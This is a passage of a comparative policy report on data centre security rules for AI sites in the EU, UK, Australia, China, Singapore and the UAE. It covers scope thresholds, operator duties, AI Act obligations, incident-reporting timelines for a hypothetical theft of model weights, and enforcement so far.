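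NIS2's preamble excludes data centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. A developer that trains a model in its own building could therefore fall outside both the EU's data centre rules and Singapore's licence, although it might come under the rules for cloud providers if it rents out computing. It is less clear whether the rules would cover a developer that uses its building to run a public chatbot, because its customers use the model without renting the machines.

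Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers commercial data storage and processing services of any size if their customers include a government, or a critical business such as a bank or power company that stores important data there. A small site with one government contract can therefore have more duties than a huge one used to train models for a private developer. This makes sense for protecting public services, but it doesn't account for the value of the models at a site.

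China's Cybersecurity Law imposes security duties on nearly every organisation that runs a network. A scheme called graded protection assigns each system to one of five levels according to how much a failure or break-in would harm citizens, public order or national security. Officials can also designate a system as critical information infrastructure, which brings extra duties. They do not publish the full list, so outsiders cannot tell how many AI data centres are on it.

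The UAE also relies on designation. Its Information Assurance Regulation applies to government bodies and to organisations that the authorities identify as critical. It sets no public threshold in megawatts, so an investor planning an AI site would have to ask officials whether it applied.

### What operators have to do

The EU has the most detailed published rules of the democracies compared here. A 2024 regulation under NIS2 sets technical requirements for data centre and cloud companies, including access control, tested backups, supplier checks, network segmentation and protection against power and cooling failures. Senior managers must approve the security measures and can be liable if the company breaks the rules. Larger companies face fines of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

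For some requirements, the regulation also lets a company leave out a control it considers inappropriate or impractical, if it writes down why. An AI cluster operator might do this where it can't put security checkpoints between thousands of accelerators. Regulators could learn from these explanations where general rules fail in AI data centres, but only if they read them and challenge the weak ones.

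Britain's duties would be broader and less specific. According to a UK government factsheet, operators above the thresholds would have to register with the communications regulator Ofcom, take proportionate security measures and report significant incidents. Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* points out that the government still has to write codes of practice. Until it does, operators can prepare for the general duty but can't know exactly what Ofcom will accept.

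The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* says the law would cover physical threats and equipment failures as well as hacking, so power and cooling systems would be included. It puts the total cost across all affected sectors at less than £150 million a year. A 1 per cent security premium would add at least $350 million to the cost of building one gigawatt-scale AI site. The government evidently expects most companies to adopt ordinary controls, not protection against the most capable foreign intelligence services.

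The bill would also let ministers direct regulators or companies to act against an imminent threat to national security. In August 2026 the government proposed a further power to stop essential services from buying from risky vendors, according to *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026). The European Commission had proposed a law against high-risk suppliers in January. Such bans could reduce the danger of tampered equipment, but they do not help much against flaws in products from trusted countries.

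Australia requires operators of critical data storage to have a written risk management programme that covers cyber, physical, staff and supply-chain risks. The cyber part must follow one of several recognised frameworks, including ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's general cybersecurity framework, or an equivalent. The board must approve an annual report to the government. Accepting existing frameworks makes it easier for companies that already undergo audits to comply, but the programme then has the same limits as those audits. For example, ISO/IEC 27001 lets a company choose its own controls.

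China's graded protection scheme is closer to RAND's security levels, because the national standard behind it describes the attackers that each level should stop. Level 3 should stop attacks by organised outside groups with considerable resources, and Level 4 should stop attacks by hostile state-level organisations. Large public cloud platforms commonly hold Level 3, and systems at that level and above need regular outside assessments.

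China therefore already has a legal scheme that explicitly refers to state attackers, while Western governments are still discussing one for AI. This is good evidence that a government can write such a requirement, but not that the requirement works. The 2019 standard sets general controls, with extra sections for systems such as clouds and industrial equipment, but it does not address the networks that connect AI accelerators. There are also no public test results showing whether a Level 4 system can keep out a foreign intelligence service.

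Singapore has not finished its requirements. Licensed companies will need physical security and cybersecurity measures, disaster recovery plans, and a process for reporting incidents. The ministry, MDDI, says in its *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) that it intends to write separate codes for cloud sites and for co-location sites, where customers install their own machines, and to accept existing audits and certificates where possible. The government can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of their turnover in Singapore.

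Singapore's consultation document says the rules for co-location sites will not cover customers' equipment that the operator doesn't control. This is fair to the operator, which may not be able to log in to those machines. But if a developer keeps its weights on its own servers in a rented hall, a thief with a stolen developer login could get in even if the operator had met every requirement for doors, power and cooling. The developer itself might not need a licence. Singapore would have to regulate the developer directly to close this gap.

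Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, gave an economic argument for the law in February 2026. Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore announces plans to tighten data centre rules* reports him as saying that it would be irresponsible to leave security entirely to commercial contracts, because failures have "spillover implications to the broader economy". This is the economists' argument about harm to outsiders, but Tan was thinking mainly of outages. In October 2023 a cooling failure at one Singapore data centre led to 2.5 million failed payments and cash-machine transactions. Singapore has much better evidence of harm from outages than anyone has of harm from stolen model weights.

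The UAE's regulation contains 188 controls. Some are compulsory for every covered organisation, while others apply depending on the organisation's risks. The controls cover familiar subjects such as staff, suppliers, access and incident response.

### Rules written for AI

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to secure AI data centres in particular. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. The duty has applied since August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

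The Act covers developers that offer such models in the EU, even if they train them elsewhere. A developer that keeps its weights in Texas could therefore have a duty under EU law to secure them adequately, although no US federal law imposes a general duty to do so. A developer that rents its servers is still accountable to the Commission and would have to pass the requirements on to the data centre operator by contract.

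A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains some of what "adequate" means. A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter must state which attackers its security should stop. These must include insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state, which together are roughly the attackers that SL3 covers. The developer must also consider other attackers it expects, which could include foreign governments, but the code does not set a fixed standard for stopping them.

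For unreleased weights, the code's measures include keeping a register of every device and place that holds a copy, encrypting stored weights, limiting who can enter the data centre, and inspecting it for unauthorised people and devices. A developer can use other measures if they achieve the same goals. The register would make a developer less likely to forget a copy. An inspector could choose a few copies from the register, find them in the building, and search other machines for unlisted copies.

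Among the leading American developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code when it appeared, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey Article 55 and show the Commission in another way that its protection is adequate. This mix of principle and guidance is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommend.

China has a recommended standard for the security of AI computing platforms, the hardware and software that run AI jobs. It does not cover a whole data centre. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, supports computing infrastructure and calls for better monitoring of AI risks, but it does not create separate controls for AI facilities.

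On 19 October 2026, the British government proposed an amendment to the bill to help it find out how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government would consult industry and write the details in later rules. The amendment might eventually lead to AI-specific duties, but it does not itself specify how operators should protect model weights.

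In the UAE, the most specific security requirements for AI sites may be the unpublished conditions that the United States places on G42's chips. If the UAE could buy equally good chips elsewhere, the United States would lose much of its influence over how G42 protects its data centres.

### A stolen model under the reporting rules

The EU's incident-reporting rules already apply to many data centre and cloud companies, so they show how a reporting duty would work after a theft of model weights. Suppose a cloud company in Germany rents servers to an AI developer. On Friday night, the cloud company's monitoring system detects an unusual amount of data leaving the site. Its security team investigates over the weekend, concludes at 9 a.m. on Monday that an intruder has probably copied the developer's weights, and immediately tells the developer.

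The company first has to decide whether the incident is significant enough to report. Under the 2024 regulation, an incident at a cloud or data centre company is significant if a suspected malicious act has compromised the confidentiality of customers' data. The theft would therefore count even if every server kept running and no customer lost service.

The clock starts when the company is reasonably certain, after an initial assessment, that a significant incident has occurred. That was on Monday, although the first alert appeared on Friday. The rule gives staff time to rule out a false alarm, but it could also tempt a company to investigate slowly. A regulator that suspected this could ask for the logs to check what the team knew on Saturday.

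| Deadline | Who reports, and to whom | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. Tuesday | Cloud company to the national authority | A warning that the incident looks malicious and may affect other countries |
| 9 a.m. Thursday | Cloud company to the national authority | A first assessment of the damage, with technical signs of the attack if available |
| Saturday | Developer to the EU's AI Office | A report on the theft, if the developer follows the code of practice |
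| One month after Thursday's report | Cloud company to the national authority | A full account of the attack, its likely cause and the response |

The first report can be short because its purpose is to get help and warn others quickly. The authority should reply with initial advice within 24 hours if possible. By Thursday the company might be able to report that the intruder used an administrator's stolen password, and list the internet addresses that received the data. Other operators could then check their own logs for those addresses. If the investigation is still open after a month, the company sends a progress report, and then a final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

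The company must also tell affected customers without undue delay when the incident is likely to harm the service they receive. The developer needs this information most urgently, because it knows what the model can do and where other copies are. A good contract should therefore require the operator to call the developer within an hour or two, rather than rely on the legal timetable.

The code of practice gives the developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of its model's weights, to the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office could then ask what safeguards a thief might remove, which the national cybersecurity authority might not have the expertise to judge. California requires developers to report unauthorised access to weights only if it leads to death or injury.

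Britain's timetable would be similar. An operator would send Ofcom a basic notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, and the National Cyber Security Centre would receive both. The bill would also cover significant incidents that compromise security without immediately disrupting a service, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Later rules will set how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it.

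After sending the full report, a British operator would have to identify and tell the customers likely to have been harmed. A developer that relied only on this notice might wait more than three days. In 72 hours, a thief still copying data at 1 megabyte per second could take another 259 gigabytes, enough for an entire one-terabyte model compressed to a quarter of its size. The notice would arrive too late to stop the theft, though it would still help the developer prepare for misuse.

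Australia gives operators 12 hours to report an incident that significantly affects the availability of a critical service, but 72 hours for other reportable incidents. A cooling failure caused by hackers could therefore have a much shorter deadline than a model theft that doesn't disrupt service. In China, operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to report serious incidents, and most other companies have four. These deadlines may let the government respond quickly, but a report written in an hour will often contain little beyond the fact that an incident occurred.

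None of these deadlines would matter if the German company had dismissed Friday's alert as a large backup, because a company can report only the incidents it recognises. Reporting rules work best when operators must also monitor outgoing data and keep logs long enough for investigators to use them.

### Rules that regulators have enforced

Of the countries compared here, China has the longest record of enforcing its rules. Police regularly publicise cases in which they have warned or fined organisations for neglecting graded protection. Most of the published fines are small, although the maximum rose to 10 million yuan in January 2026. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan under several data and cybersecurity laws, mainly for how it handled personal information. These cases don't show how secure China's AI data centres are, and the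 government decides which cases to publicise.

The EU has so far spent much of its effort getting its members to adopt NIS2. They had until October 2024 to write it into national law, but in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not fully done so. The Commission could not fine AI developers under Article 55 of the AI Act until August 2026, and it does not appear to have fined any by early December.

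Australia's duties for critical data storage have been in force for several years, and the Department of Home Affairs can order a company to fix a seriously deficient risk programme. At first the department emphasised education over penalties. It does not appear to have publicly penalised a data centre operator for poor security, so it is hard to judge how strictly the department interprets the rules.

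Britain has had cybersecurity regulations for essential services since 2018, but the government says in its summary of the new bill that enforcement is not as effective or clear as it could be. The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to debate the bill again on 7 December. Even after it passes, the duties on data centres will start only when ministers make further regulations.

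Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a House of Lords committee thought the bill would provide "useful baseline requirements" but was limited in scope. The committee also wanted regulators to have enough staff and money to enforce the rules. The bill would help by letting them recover the full cost of their work from the companies they regulate. Ofcom could then hire specialists in AI hardware without waiting for a larger government budget, although it would have to compete for them with very wealthy employers.

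Singapore has not yet begun to enforce its new licences. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Jacob, Poon and Choo, 2026) reports that a related part of the country's Cybersecurity Act, covering major cloud and data centre companies, was also not yet in force. After a series of failures in 2023, including the October outage, the banking regulator barred DBS, the country's largest bank, from making non-essential changes to its computer systems for six months. DBS depended on a data centre run by another company, which had no comparable legal duty to keep its service running. The new law gives the government a way to act against the data centre operator as well.

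The UAE has published little about whether it inspects data centres or penalises them for poor security. This may be normal for a system that involves national security agencies, but it leaves foreign developers to rely on contracts, private audits and the American export conditions.

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Place | Security in the AI plan | General law and the sites it covers | AI-specific duty | Enforcer | Enforcement so far |
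|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | One broad recommendation | Pending bill: 1 MW, or 10 MW for sites serving only their owner | None yet | Ofcom | None under the new rules |
| European Union | Secure European cloud for critical uses | NIS2: medium-sized and larger data centre companies | AI Act: developers must protect powerful models and their physical infrastructure | National authorities, and the Commission for AI | Warnings to member states, no known AI Act security fine |
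| Australia | Relies mainly on existing laws | Critical Infrastructure Act: depends on the customers served | None | Department of Home Affairs | No known public penalty for a data centre |
| China | General calls for secure computing | Cybersecurity Law: nearly all networks, with stricter duties for higher levels | Recommended framework only | Police, the Cyberspace Administration and sector regulators | Frequent fines and warnings, mostly outside AI |
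| Singapore | Higher security baseline for AI | Digital Infrastructure Bill: cloud and co-location sites of 10 MW or more | None | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Licensing has not begun |
| United Arab Emirates | No detailed standard | Information Assurance Regulation: government and designated critical bodies | American conditions on chips, terms unpublished | UAE authorities, and the US for chip conditions | Little public information |
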